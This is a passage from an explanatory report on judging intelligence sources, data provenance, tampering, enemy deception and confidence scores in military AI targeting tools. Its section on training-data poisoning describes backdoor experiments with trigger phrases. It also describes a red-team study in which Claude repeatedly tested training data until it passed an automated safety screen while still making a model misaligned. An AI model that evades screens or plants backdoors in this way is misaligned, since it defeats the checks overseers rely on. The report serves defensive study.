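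Both studies removed the context that a working analyst would have, and only 62 per cent of the analysts in the later one said they knew the scales. Even so, people differ enough in what they take a grade to mean that a commander should ask why a source was given its grade. An F may only mean that the source is new. Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, quotes NATO's 2003 wording, which describes an A source as "tried and trusted", and a source cannot meet that standard with its first report.

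Samet proposed replacing the two grades with one number, the probability that the report is true given everything known, including the source's past record. Officers would no longer have to guess what "fairly reliable" means. But a single number can hide which other reports the analyst had already taken into account, and anyone who then adds those reports will count them twice.

### Two reports or one?

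A content grade of 1 has the same problem, because it means that other sources confirm the report. Samet asked what the grade is worth if a few sources confirm each other by repeating the same highly improbable item.

Suppose the staff think there is a 20 per cent chance that soldiers sleep in the compound, or odds of 1 to 4. An informant says they do. The staff would be four times as likely to receive this report if soldiers slept there as if they did not. That likelihood ratio of 4 brings the odds to 4 to 4, or 50 per cent. An allied service then sends a report of the same strength. If the ally has its own independent source, the odds become 16 to 4 and the probability 80 per cent. If the ally has only passed on the same informant's claim, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

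Whether two reports are independent or copies of the same report can decide whether to strike. A commander who considers a wrong strike three times as bad as a missed target should accept at most a 25 per cent chance of error. Suppose two independent reports leave a 20 per cent chance of error, while two copies leave 50 per cent. The commander could then accept the risk with the independent reports but not with the copies. The text of the reports could be the same in both cases.

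The staff often will not know whether the ally's report is a copy. Suppose they think it equally likely to be a copy or independent, and that an independent source would report soldiers 80 per cent of the time if they were there and 20 per cent of the time if they were not. A copy always agrees with the original. The chance that the ally's report agrees is therefore 90 per cent if the soldiers are there (the average of 100 and 80) and 60 per cent if they are not (the average of 100 and 20). This gives a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 50 to only 60 per cent. A report known to be independent would have raised it to 80 per cent, so an even chance of copying removes two thirds of the gain.

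An officer can also be too cautious. One who dismisses the ally's report as a probable copy, when the ally had its own source, stays at 50 per cent and may let a real target go.

### How fusion hides repetition

Double counting can happen even when the software works correctly and every source is honest. Suppose a brigade sends its estimate of the compound to its division. The division's tool combines the estimate with other material and sends "probable barracks" to an ally, which includes this in a daily summary that goes back to the brigade. Because the summary has a new author, date and wording, the brigade's software treats it as fresh evidence and raises the probability from 50 to 80 per cent. If the information goes round again, the figure reaches 94 per cent, though it still rests on one conversation with one informant.

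The simplest way to avoid counting an observation twice is to give it an identifier that stays with it through every summary and merger. Before combining two reports, the software can then check whether they contain the same identifier and count that observation once. Headquarters can also exchange observations, or only those that are new since the last message, and let each recipient draw its own conclusion. When the origin is unknown, the safe rule is to treat matching reports as one source until someone shows they are separate. This prevents false certainty but discards real confirmation when records are poor.

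Secrecy makes sources harder to trace. Under ODNI's rules, an agency preparing a less classified copy of an analysis should modify the source notes or, if necessary, remove them. An allied officer with two such copies may then be unable to tell that both rely on the same interview. One type of document identifier is unclassified and may remain when the rest of the note is removed. Matching identifiers would show that two analyses cite the same document, but not that two different documents came from the same person, whose name is usually what the agency is protecting. A commander could still ask someone with access to both files whether the two sources are independent of each other, which that person could answer without revealing who the sources are.

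### Taking a source away

Another way to find a shared source is to remove a source and see what remains. *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (Friedman, Rye and colleagues, 2020) presents a prototype for this, funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The prototype stores the history of an analysis in W3C's format, along with the judgements people and programs have made about each item. An analyst can select a conclusion and see its whole history as a diagram.

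The prototype identifies which combinations of sources and processing steps are enough to support each conclusion. When the user switches off a source or step, every combination that includes it fails. The conclusion stands as long as at least one combination remains intact.

Friedman and colleagues showed how a user can test what a conclusion depends on, using the fictional question of whether a cargo ship called the *Lady Ada* had been in the United States. Three sources suggested that it had: the position the ship broadcast, an article from a shipping news service and a Twitter post. The user first switched off everything the ship had reported about itself, a reasonable test because a crew can broadcast a false position. The article and the post still supported the conclusion. When the user also switched off the software step that picks out names in text, the conclusion was no longer supported.

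The article and the post came from different sources, but the same kind of program had processed both, so a systematic error in that processing could have affected both. The evidence about the compound could have the same weakness if one model had interpreted photographs from three satellites. Counting sources would not reveal this problem, so a provenance record has to include how the information was processed as well as where it came from.

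The prototype can also show what depends on a doubtful document. In another test, a user gave one document a confidence of 0.1 out of 1, and the display coloured everything that relied on it. When the user removed the document, the remaining evidence still supported the conclusion. Where several lines of evidence meet, the user can show the lowest, highest or average confidence among them. If two reports each support a probability of 50 per cent, all three rules give 50 per cent. That is correct if the reports are copies, but too low if they are independent, as in the example above, where the result should be 80 per cent. Friedman and colleagues note that a more sophisticated method could give credit for corroboration. Such a method would also bring back the risk of double counting wherever the record of origins is incomplete.

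Missing entries are a serious problem for any display of this kind. The prototype assumes that every program logs its work correctly, completely and in suitable detail, and Friedman and colleagues warn that otherwise its results become unusable or misleading. Suppose the ally's report on the compound relies on the informant, but the log doesn't record the link. An analyst who switches the informant off will see the ally's report still supporting the label, and will conclude that the evidence is stronger than it is. A display should therefore show where the history is incomplete, so that analysts don't mistake a report with a missing source for an independent one.

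Friedman and colleagues had not yet tested the prototype with users, so their work does not show that it improves judgement. Their example was also small. They say that the full diagram for a very large processing system would be informative only with a filter that shows the items that most affect confidence. A commander with only a few minutes could use something much shorter, such as the number of separate observations, the date of the latest one, and any single source or program whose removal would change the label. Somebody would still have to check what the filter leaves out.

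### A known origin and a false report

Even a complete record cannot show that the barracks has become a clinic, but it would show that the "three sources" are only a photograph from 2016 and one informant. The informant may have an A grade and be honest, yet be describing the barracks as it was before the soldiers left. To find out, the officer who conducted the interview would have to ask when the informant last saw the soldiers and whether it was in person. The record would give the commander good reason to have those questions asked and to order a new photograph.

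## How can tampering and enemy deception be noticed?

Suppose an intruder breaks into the target database and moves the compound's coordinates by 300 metres, onto a block of flats. If the analyst digitally signed the original record, software can detect the change. But an enemy could also leave the database alone and park a wooden dummy rocket launcher in the yard before the satellite passes. The resulting photograph would pass every integrity check because nobody has altered it.

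### What the checks on a file prove

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one digit of a coordinate gives a completely different one. If the hash of the compound's record matches the one the analyst stored in 2016, the contents have not changed since. However, calculating a hash requires no secret, so an intruder who can edit both the record and the stored hash can replace the hash with a new one. To prevent this, staff need to sign the original hash or keep it somewhere else.

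To make a digital signature, the analyst's software combines the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these contents, but that person may have stolen the key. It also doesn't show that the file is recent. An enemy who obtains a signed photograph of an empty road in March can send it again in September, and the signature will still be valid. To catch this, the camera has to sign the time of capture along with the photograph, and somebody has to check that time.

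An access log lists which accounts opened, changed or copied a record, and when. It can show that a particular account moved the coordinates at 02:14 on a Sunday, though someone other than the account's owner may have been using it. An intruder with administrator's rights may be able to erase the entry. A common remedy is a ledger that only accepts additions. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so deleting an entry breaks the chain. Such a ledger can also reveal a missing record, which signatures on individual records cannot. If an intruder deletes a 2019 note that the soldiers have left the compound, the remaining records about the place will still have valid signatures.

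Chain of custody is the record of who held an item at each moment after it was collected. It is especially important for physical objects, such as a prisoner's phone or the memory card from a drone. If nobody knows where the card was on Tuesday night, that gap shows when someone could have tampered with it, though it doesn't prove that anyone did. Once a technician has copied the card and taken a hash, later changes to the copy are easy to detect.

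The main official advice on these measures is *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies want organisations to sign their original training data, and anyone who revises it to sign the revision. Any lasting change, even cropping an image, should become a new entry, and a signed, append-only ledger should hold the history so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed. Engineers should check the database's certificate whenever they use the database for a training run. If the check fails, they should stop the run and audit the database. The agencies also recommend signature methods that can resist quantum computers, a sensible precaution for target records that may stay in use for a decade or more.

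Other checks examine the values in a file. *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority*, an opinion piece by Blake, a security vendor's chief architect, describes gateways between military networks that reject data in the wrong format or outside an accepted range. Such a gateway could block an impossible latitude of 95 degrees, but it would accept the compound's coordinates if they had been shifted by 300 metres.

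A failed check is a good reason to stop using a file but often weak evidence of an attack. Suppose 50 files fail checks at a headquarters in one month, 49 because faulty transfers damaged them and one because an enemy altered it. Any one failure then has only a 1 in 50 chance of being the result of an attack. Either way, the staff first need a clean copy from the original source. Security staff can then look for signs of an intruder, such as several failures that trace back to one account.

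### Pictures with and without credentials

A content credential is a signed note that a camera or editing program attaches to a picture, video or other media file, describing its origin and any edits. The signature shows who made those claims. The usual format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), which the agency wrote with Australian, Canadian and British partners, warns that a credential alone does not establish whether a picture is "true".

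People can remove the note from a file, so a "durable" credential also includes a digital watermark and a fingerprint of the content, which software can use to find the note again.

According to the NSA and its partners, a missing credential should not automatically make a picture less trustworthy. Credentials are generally optional, and people may leave them out for privacy, commercial or technical reasons. How suspicious a missing credential is depends on how many genuine pictures have one. If 5 per cent of genuine pictures and 1 per cent of fakes have credentials, a missing credential is only 1.04 times as common among fakes as among genuine pictures. It would raise the probability that a picture is fake from 50 to 51 per cent.

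Now suppose a brigade has put signing cameras on all its drones, and 95 per cent of their genuine pictures arrive with the credential intact. If 1 per cent of fakes still have one, a missing credential is about 20 times as common among fakes as among genuine pictures, and it raises the same even chance that a picture is fake to about 95 per cent. Staff can therefore take a resident's photograph of the compound seriously without a credential, but they should be wary of a picture without one that supposedly came from the brigade's own drone.

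A fake can also carry a valid credential if the device that signs it is not secure. In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image that a C2PA checker accepted as an unedited photograph from a Google Pixel phone. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, he blames weaknesses in Android phone security that let an attacker sign a file that never came from the camera's sensor (Buchanan, 2026).

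Apple has tried to make tampering harder with an iPhone 18 Pro feature that has the camera sensor sign the raw data before any other part of the phone can change it. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) explains that the phone also records the earliest and latest times the picture could have been taken. If a sensor's pictures differ too much from what the hardware should produce, Apple can revoke them all. Gregory has worked on similar tools since people began dismissing real footage from places like Syria as fake. Credentials may be most useful for proving that such footage is genuine.

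Even a sensor that works perfectly will sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen. Gregory calls this a common attack and notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the company's fraud checks test for it.

### Genuine data about a staged scene

In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls that his first mission in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, on the night of 5 January 2025, was to make a fake radio call. The people there knew that Russian forces were listening. Any Russian recording of the call would have been an authentic recording of false information.

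Decoys exploit the same gap. In 2022 Ukraine put out wooden replicas of the American HIMARS rocket launcher, and American and Ukrainian officials said that these drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles within weeks. Other decoys fool radar. The American ADM-160, launched from the air, makes enemy radar track false aircraft, according to *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* (Griessel, 2026). In September 2026, *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reported that wreckage had provided the clearest evidence yet that US forces were using it over Iran, but wreckage comes too late to help a radar operator decide whether to fire.

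Ships broadcast positions that they usually calculate from satellite navigation signals, so anyone who imitates those signals can make a ship with working equipment report the wrong place. In 2024, ship-tracking maps showed dozens of merchant vessels at Beirut's airport for this reason. Those positions were obviously wrong, but a ship shown at sea a few kilometres from its true position would look normal.

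People also plant false material where analysts collect public information. In March 2022 hackers used a Ukrainian television channel's website to post a fabricated video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to surrender. A tool that gathered news from the site would have recorded the video's origin correctly, even though the video was fake. Zelensky soon exposed the fake by releasing his own video, which viewers could compare with it.

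Cryptography can secure the path from a sensor to the commander, but these deceptions happen before the data enters that path. The main defence is therefore to observe the same thing by another method that the trick does not fool. More observations of the same kind may add nothing. If a wooden decoy launcher looks real to a camera, photographs from ten different drones are no better than one photograph.

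A heat sensor can help distinguish real launchers from dummies. Suppose the staff think a launcher is equally likely to be real or a dummy, and the sensor gives a warm reading for 80 per cent of real launchers but only 20 per cent of dummies. A warm reading then raises the probability that the launcher is real to 80 per cent. If the enemy puts heaters in its dummies so that 70 per cent of them give a warm reading, the same reading raises the probability to only 53 per cent. A sensor is most useful before the enemy has prepared for it, and each additional kind of sensor gives the enemy another signal to imitate.

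Human sources can notice things that a sensor above the town cannot, such as two men lifting the "launcher" off a lorry. They can also lie, or mistake the dummy for a real launcher when they see it from the road. An informant adds most when they can see the facts for themselves, as a mechanic or a cook at the site could.

The independence of sources is especially hard to judge on the web. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest that developers could trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, because an attacker would then have to plant it on many of them. This works less well if the sites copy one another.

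### Poison in the training data

Someone who poisons a model's training data may make the model less accurate in general or plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor could recognise vehicles normally in every test and fail only when a certain pattern is in view.

Developers often train on text and pictures from the web, which they do not control. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that when a dataset is a list of web addresses, somebody can change the content at an address after the compilers have checked it. They estimate that controlling enough of such a dataset costs roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 in some cases. If the compilers recorded a hash of each item (a short code computed from its content), a developer who downloads the items later can discard any that have changed. A hash gives no protection if the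 item was already bad when the compilers added it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to create a harmless backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

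Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size they tested, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the poison made up 0.00016 per cent of their training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained existing models further, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

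Anthropic cautions that these were simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The experiments did not establish whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers usually do afterwards, and more training on clean data slowly weakened one of them. The models processed text, so the figure of 250 should not be applied directly to a system that finds launchers in satellite images.

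In one experiment with images, adding correctly labelled data strengthened the effect of poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, took a small network that could read handwritten digits and trained it further on data that included 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all falsely labelled 7. They then tested the network on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned. When these digits had the patch, the network misread 9.8 per cent of them as 7. When the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. The network almost never made this mistake when the patch was absent.

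Clarke and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. In the poisoned pictures, the patch always appears with a low digit, so either could predict the label 7. The clean pictures show low digits with their correct labels, which makes the patch the better predictor.

They found the same effect in a language model. They trained it on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model, which had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German and had no visible effect by themselves. When the team mixed them with 100,000 ordinary lists, the model gave German answers to 72 per cent of the test prompts that mentioned a particular name. Apart from the digit network, the team tested only two small language models, in both cases by further training an existing model. In some tests, unrelated clean data weakened or removed the effect.

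### Can inspection certify training data?

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise organisations to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data and models are free from known compromised data. Such a certificate would not cover compromised data that has yet to be detected, and the agencies call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor".

An inspector who reads a sample of the training data is unlikely to find poison as rare as in Souly and colleagues' experiment. If every document in their largest training set had been as long as the average poisoned one, the set would have contained about 155 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, and would have to read about 430,000 for an even chance.

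Automated screening can cover an entire dataset but may miss tampering. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude write training data that passed an automated safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers would reject. Claude could test its data against the screen repeatedly, and it succeeded after enough attempts. The exercise was deliberately one-sided, and Anthropic uses other defences too. Still, a clean result is weaker evidence if the supplier could test its data against the same screen beforehand, much as an accuracy score is weaker evidence if the supplier chose the test images.

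Clarke and colleagues found that two datasets may each look harmless and have little effect when engineers train on them separately, yet produce a backdoor together. Even if every inspection was perfect, engineers therefore cannot safely apply one dataset's certificate to a mixture. They need to test the model they trained on the mixture, though even that may miss a backdoor if nobody knows the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' tests, backdoored models usually behaved normally even when testers used phrases that resembled the trigger.

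The experiments also cast doubt on one of the agencies' recommendations, to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. The agencies limit this to cases with few poisoned examples, but in the experiment with only 250 poisoned documents among millions, extra clean data did not prevent the backdoor. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, it helped to create one. Clean data can sometimes weaken a poison, but engineers should measure the effect on their own model before they rely on it.

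A certificate is still useful if it gives specifics, such as the hash of the exact dataset, who supplied and inspected it, which tests were run, and how the finished model performed. If somebody later discovers a bad supplier, engineers can use these details to find the affected models and retrain them. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising source tags before mixing data, because a model could learn a tag as a trigger, but they have not tested this. Engineers should therefore keep provenance records outside the training examples, where they can read them but the model does not learn from them.

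### What operators and engineers can see

| Sign | Who can see it | Possible innocent cause | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed signature, or no credential on a picture from the unit's own signing camera | Operator, if the display shows it | A bad transfer, or a program that saved the file again | Get the original |
| A photograph and a heat or radar reading disagree | Operator or analyst | The sensors looked at different times | Compare the times, then use a third method |
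| An impossible position, such as a ship on land | Operator | A conversion error | Look for the object with radar or a camera |
| A sudden change in what a model detects | Operator | New weather or a new software version | Send examples to the engineers and use other evidence meanwhile |
| A hash mismatch or a gap in the ledger | Engineers | An unrecorded correction | Stop the training run and audit the data |
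| An odd feature that always appears with one label | Engineers | All the pictures came from one base | Test the model with and without the feature |

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, a slow decline in a model's performance is more likely to come from drift, in which conditions gradually come to differ from the training data, while an abrupt change is more likely to come from an attack. This helps in deciding what to investigate first, but drift can also be abrupt, as in the agencies' own example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. A patient enemy could also make small changes over months.

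Engineers can investigate further than operators because they have the training data, the model's settings and its earlier versions. Some researchers look for the training examples that caused a harmful behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests whether training on such examples would adjust a model's settings in a similar direction to training on the harmful outputs. Even if this works, someone must first recognise an output as harmful.

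An operator can't do any of this from a targeting display. A model with a backdoor works normally until the trigger appears, and then its wrong answer may look like any other answer. The operator's best chance of catching the mistake is to compare the answer with evidence that never passed through the model, such as an analyst's own reading of the original image or a report from someone near the compound.

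## Does a tool's confidence score hold in the conditions at hand?

A model that labels a rocket launcher in a drone photograph usually attaches a confidence score to the label, such as 0.92. The model produces the score as it chooses the label, so the commander has it before making any decision. If the score can be read as a probability, the label has an 8 per cent chance of being wrong. The commander can safely read it that way only if somebody has compared the model's scores with how often its labels were correct in similar conditions.

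### What the number means

An image model calculates a raw score for each label it can give, say "launcher", "lorry" and "tank". A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest becomes the confidence score. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) give two reasons for not treating these numbers as probabilities. First, developers train the model to choose the right label, which gives no particular reason to believe that a score of 0.999 is safer than one of 0.95. Second, because the numbers must add up to 1, the model cannot output "none of the above", so it has to label a combine harvester as a launcher, a lorry or a tank.

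Scores are calibrated if nine in ten of the outputs scored 0.9 are right, eight in ten of those scored 0.8, and so on. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

P(label is right, given score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Few outputs have exactly the same score, so testers sort them into bands and compare each band's average score with the share of its labels that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

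expected calibration error = sum over bands of (cases in band ÷ all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose testers check 1,000 labels from an invented launcher detector.

| Average confidence in band | Labels | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 219 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.021 |
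| 0.95 | 400 | 332 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.048 |

The weighted gaps add up to 0.081, so confidence differs from accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average. But the gap is largest in the top band, where a commander is most likely to act. Labels scored 0.95 are wrong 17 per cent of the time, so a commander who accepts at most a 10 per cent chance of error could trust them by mistake. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any band, which here is 0.12.

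A small calibration error doesn't make a score useful. If a tool is right 80 per cent of the time and gives every label a score of 0.8, its calibration error is zero, but an officer still can't tell from the scores which labels are wrong. A buyer should ask both how well the scores are calibrated and how well they separate right labels from wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on the same photographs. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. One likely reason is that a large network can learn to label nearly all its training images correctly, and can then improve its training score only by becoming more confident. Both networks are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model will do, but it is a reason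 to test one.

Temperature scaling was the repair that worked best in their experiments. Engineers divide all the raw scores by one number before applying softmax, and choose the number that makes the scores fit a set of labelled images the model did not train on. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, this does not change accuracy, because the label with the highest raw score stays the same. The correction may be wrong in new conditions, where images may not resemble the ones the engineers used.

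### Rare targets and false alarms

A well-calibrated confidence score can become misleading if real targets are rarer than they were in the test, even when the images look the same.

Recall is the share of real targets that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly marks 1 per cent of other vehicles as launchers. A brigade uses it at a known missile base and then across open country.

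| | Missile base | Open country |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles scanned | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Launchers among them | 100 | 100 |
| Launchers found | 95 | 95 |
| Other vehicles wrongly marked | 9 | 999 |
| Precision | 91% | 9% |

The detector is equally good in both places. In open country it classifies 99 per cent of vehicles correctly, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, but ten out of eleven detections are false alarms. A detector that never marked anything would classify 99.9 per cent of vehicles correctly.

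The base rate, or how common launchers are among the vehicles scanned, also changes what a confidence score means. Suppose testers calibrated the scores on a set of pictures in which half the vehicles were launchers. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1, so a launcher is nine times as likely as another vehicle to get that score. At the missile base, where the odds before seeing the picture are 1 to 9, the same score raises them to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. In open country, where the odds start at 1 to 999, it raises them to 9 to 999, or less than 1 per cent. Testers have good reason to include many launchers in a test set, since they would learn little about recall from thousands of lorries. But they then have to adjust the scores for the place where the tool will be used, which requires an estimate of how common launchers are there.

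Police in Roseville, California, had a similar experience with licence plate cameras. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of 1,427 alerts about stolen cars or cars used in felonies were wrong. Few passing cars are stolen, so false alerts can outnumber correct ones even when mistakes are rare. An outdated list of stolen cars would also produce false alerts.

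Staff can reduce false alarms by raising the minimum score for showing a detection, but they will then miss more real targets. An opponent's camouflage makes them miss even more. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, said that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are hidden (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

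### Drift and unfamiliar inputs

A confidence score can also become misleading when conditions come to differ from the training data, which is called drift. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco that then encounters snow in Boston. Engineers who know about the move can prepare for snow, but changes that nobody expected are harder to handle. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) describes how models of shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020 when the pandemic changed people's habits.

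When conditions change, a tool's accuracy may fall while its confidence stays high. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, finds that confidence scores often stop matching accuracy in new settings, and that the mismatch can differ by type of object, size or region. A detector could therefore be overconfident about small vehicles and underconfident about large ones in the same photograph. Engineers need correctly labelled examples from the new setting to fix the scores, and they may have none at the start of a campaign.

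Recalibrating a detector's confidence scores doesn't make it better at detecting objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment with foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the scores, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Recalibration is still useful, because the operator would at least see from lower scores that the detections are less reliable. But if engineers choose a cut-off score using clear images, they cannot promise that the detector will miss the same share of targets in fog.

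Confidence can even rise as inputs become stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, explain this for a very common type of network. Such a network divides all possible inputs into regions and applies a simple linear formula within each one. Some regions extend without limit, so an input that moves further and further from the training data eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between raw scores keep growing with distance. With two labels, softmax converts the gap into confidence like this:

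confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

If a classifier's raw score for "launcher" is 2 points higher than its score for "lorry", its confidence in "launcher" is 0.88. For an input about three times as far from the training data, the lead grows to 6 points and confidence rises to 0.998, even though no training image resembled that input.

This proof concerns extreme distances, and a photograph cannot reach them because each pixel has a maximum brightness. A snowy road or a steep camera angle is a much smaller change. When confidence is high in those cases, it is probably because the picture shares some feature with the launchers in the training set and the model has no label for anything else.

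One remedy is to add a label for everything outside the known classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable extra class will dominate the original ones as inputs move far from the training data. Rudner and Toner argue that a "none of the above" label is not feasible in general, since developers cannot collect examples of everything it would cover. Both can be right, because the proof covers very distant inputs, while the model may place a crane lorry seen from an unusual angle quite close to a launcher.

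Rudner and Toner sort the methods for estimating a model's uncertainty into four groups.

| Method | How it can reveal an unfamiliar input | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic methods | Engineers train the model to give low confidence on examples from outside its task | They cannot supply every kind of strange input |
| Ensembles | Several models examine the input, and disagreement signals uncertainty | All of them may make the same mistake |
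| Conformal prediction | The tool gives a range of answers that should include the truth, say, 95% of the time, and a wide range signals uncertainty | The guarantee holds only if new data resembles the old |
| Bayesian inference | Each internal setting has a range of possible values, and the spread of answers signals uncertainty | Large networks need approximations, which lose the guarantee |

Ensembles often work well in practice, but Rudner and Toner advise against relying on them where users must be sure of detecting when the tool will fail. Conformal prediction has the strongest mathematical basis, but its assumption is the least suitable because its guarantee doesn't hold in the conditions that worry a commander.

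Some checks don't depend on the model. Software can compare the sensor, season and viewing angle of a new image with those in the training set, and flag the image if nothing matches. Engineers can also compare this week's images with last month's to detect gradual drift. This shows them that the images have changed, but they can't tell whether accuracy has fallen unless analysts label a random sample of the new images.

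### Accuracy outside familiar conditions

The best-known military case is a US Air Force test of an experimental target recogniser. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported the account of Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for multiple missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

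The 90 per cent was therefore the program's own confidence, not a measured accuracy. If both figures describe the same outputs, confidence exceeded accuracy by 65 percentage points. An operator who accepted the labels because of their scores would have been wrong three times in four.

Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that programs become brittle when too many of their training images come from one vantage point. That is hard to avoid with a Russian or Chinese missile that few people can photograph from every side. It is unclear from Simpson's account how much of the fall was due to the angle, because the sensor and the number of missiles also changed. He also did not say how many test images there were.

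A newer experiment varied only the angle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images, always with the same number of training images. The network was right 57 per cent of the time on average when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Random guessing would score 2.5 per cent. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, because it left fewer images at the angle that mattered most.

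Changing the scene reduced accuracy even more. Shaya trained the network on two simple scenes, where it labelled 96.8 per cent of held-out images correctly. In three cluttered scenes it had not trained on, it labelled 22.8 per cent correctly. This was partly because the network had learned to use the ground around the vehicles. In the benchmark's ordinary test, where training and test images came from the same places, a network trained and tested on images with the vehicle blacked out still named the right vehicle 63.3 per cent of the time. In the new scenes, showing only the vehicle raised accuracy from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent.

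A model first trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more. A model could therefore score high on a supplier's test largely by recognizing the fields where the supplier parked the vehicles.

Shaya also found a danger in incomplete image libraries. When the network had a gap of 45 degrees around the test angle, with no images of any vehicle from near that angle, it was right 22.4 per cent of the time. When it had images of most vehicles at the test angle, but not of a few, its accuracy on those few fell to 9 per cent, and it labelled most of them as vehicles for which it had images. An armed force is likely to have many pictures of common lorries and few of a rare enemy launcher, so a similar effect could lead a tool to mark the launcher on the map as a lorry.

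Shaya tested civilian vehicles and measured accuracy, but did not check whether confidence fell with it. The tests make Simpson's figure of 25 per cent accuracy easier to believe, but they give no further evidence about his figure of 90 per cent confidence.

### What the public figures show about Maven

The most quoted figures for Maven are also old. Livingstone, in an article that Air Force Times also carried, writes that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. She credits Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, so the figures are second-hand and describe the system as it was at least two years ago. Her article also says the Air Force result came from "real conditions", although Defense One described a test.

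The Maven figures leave out several things a commander would need. They do not define "correctly", which could refer to precision, recall or something else. They also do not include analysts' accuracy in bad conditions. Analysts may do worse in snow too, so the drop below 30 per cent does not show that a person would have done better with the same images. The figures also omit Maven's average confidence. If its scores fell to 0.3 along with its accuracy, operators had a fair warning, but if they stayed at 0.9, the tool had the same fault as Simpson's.

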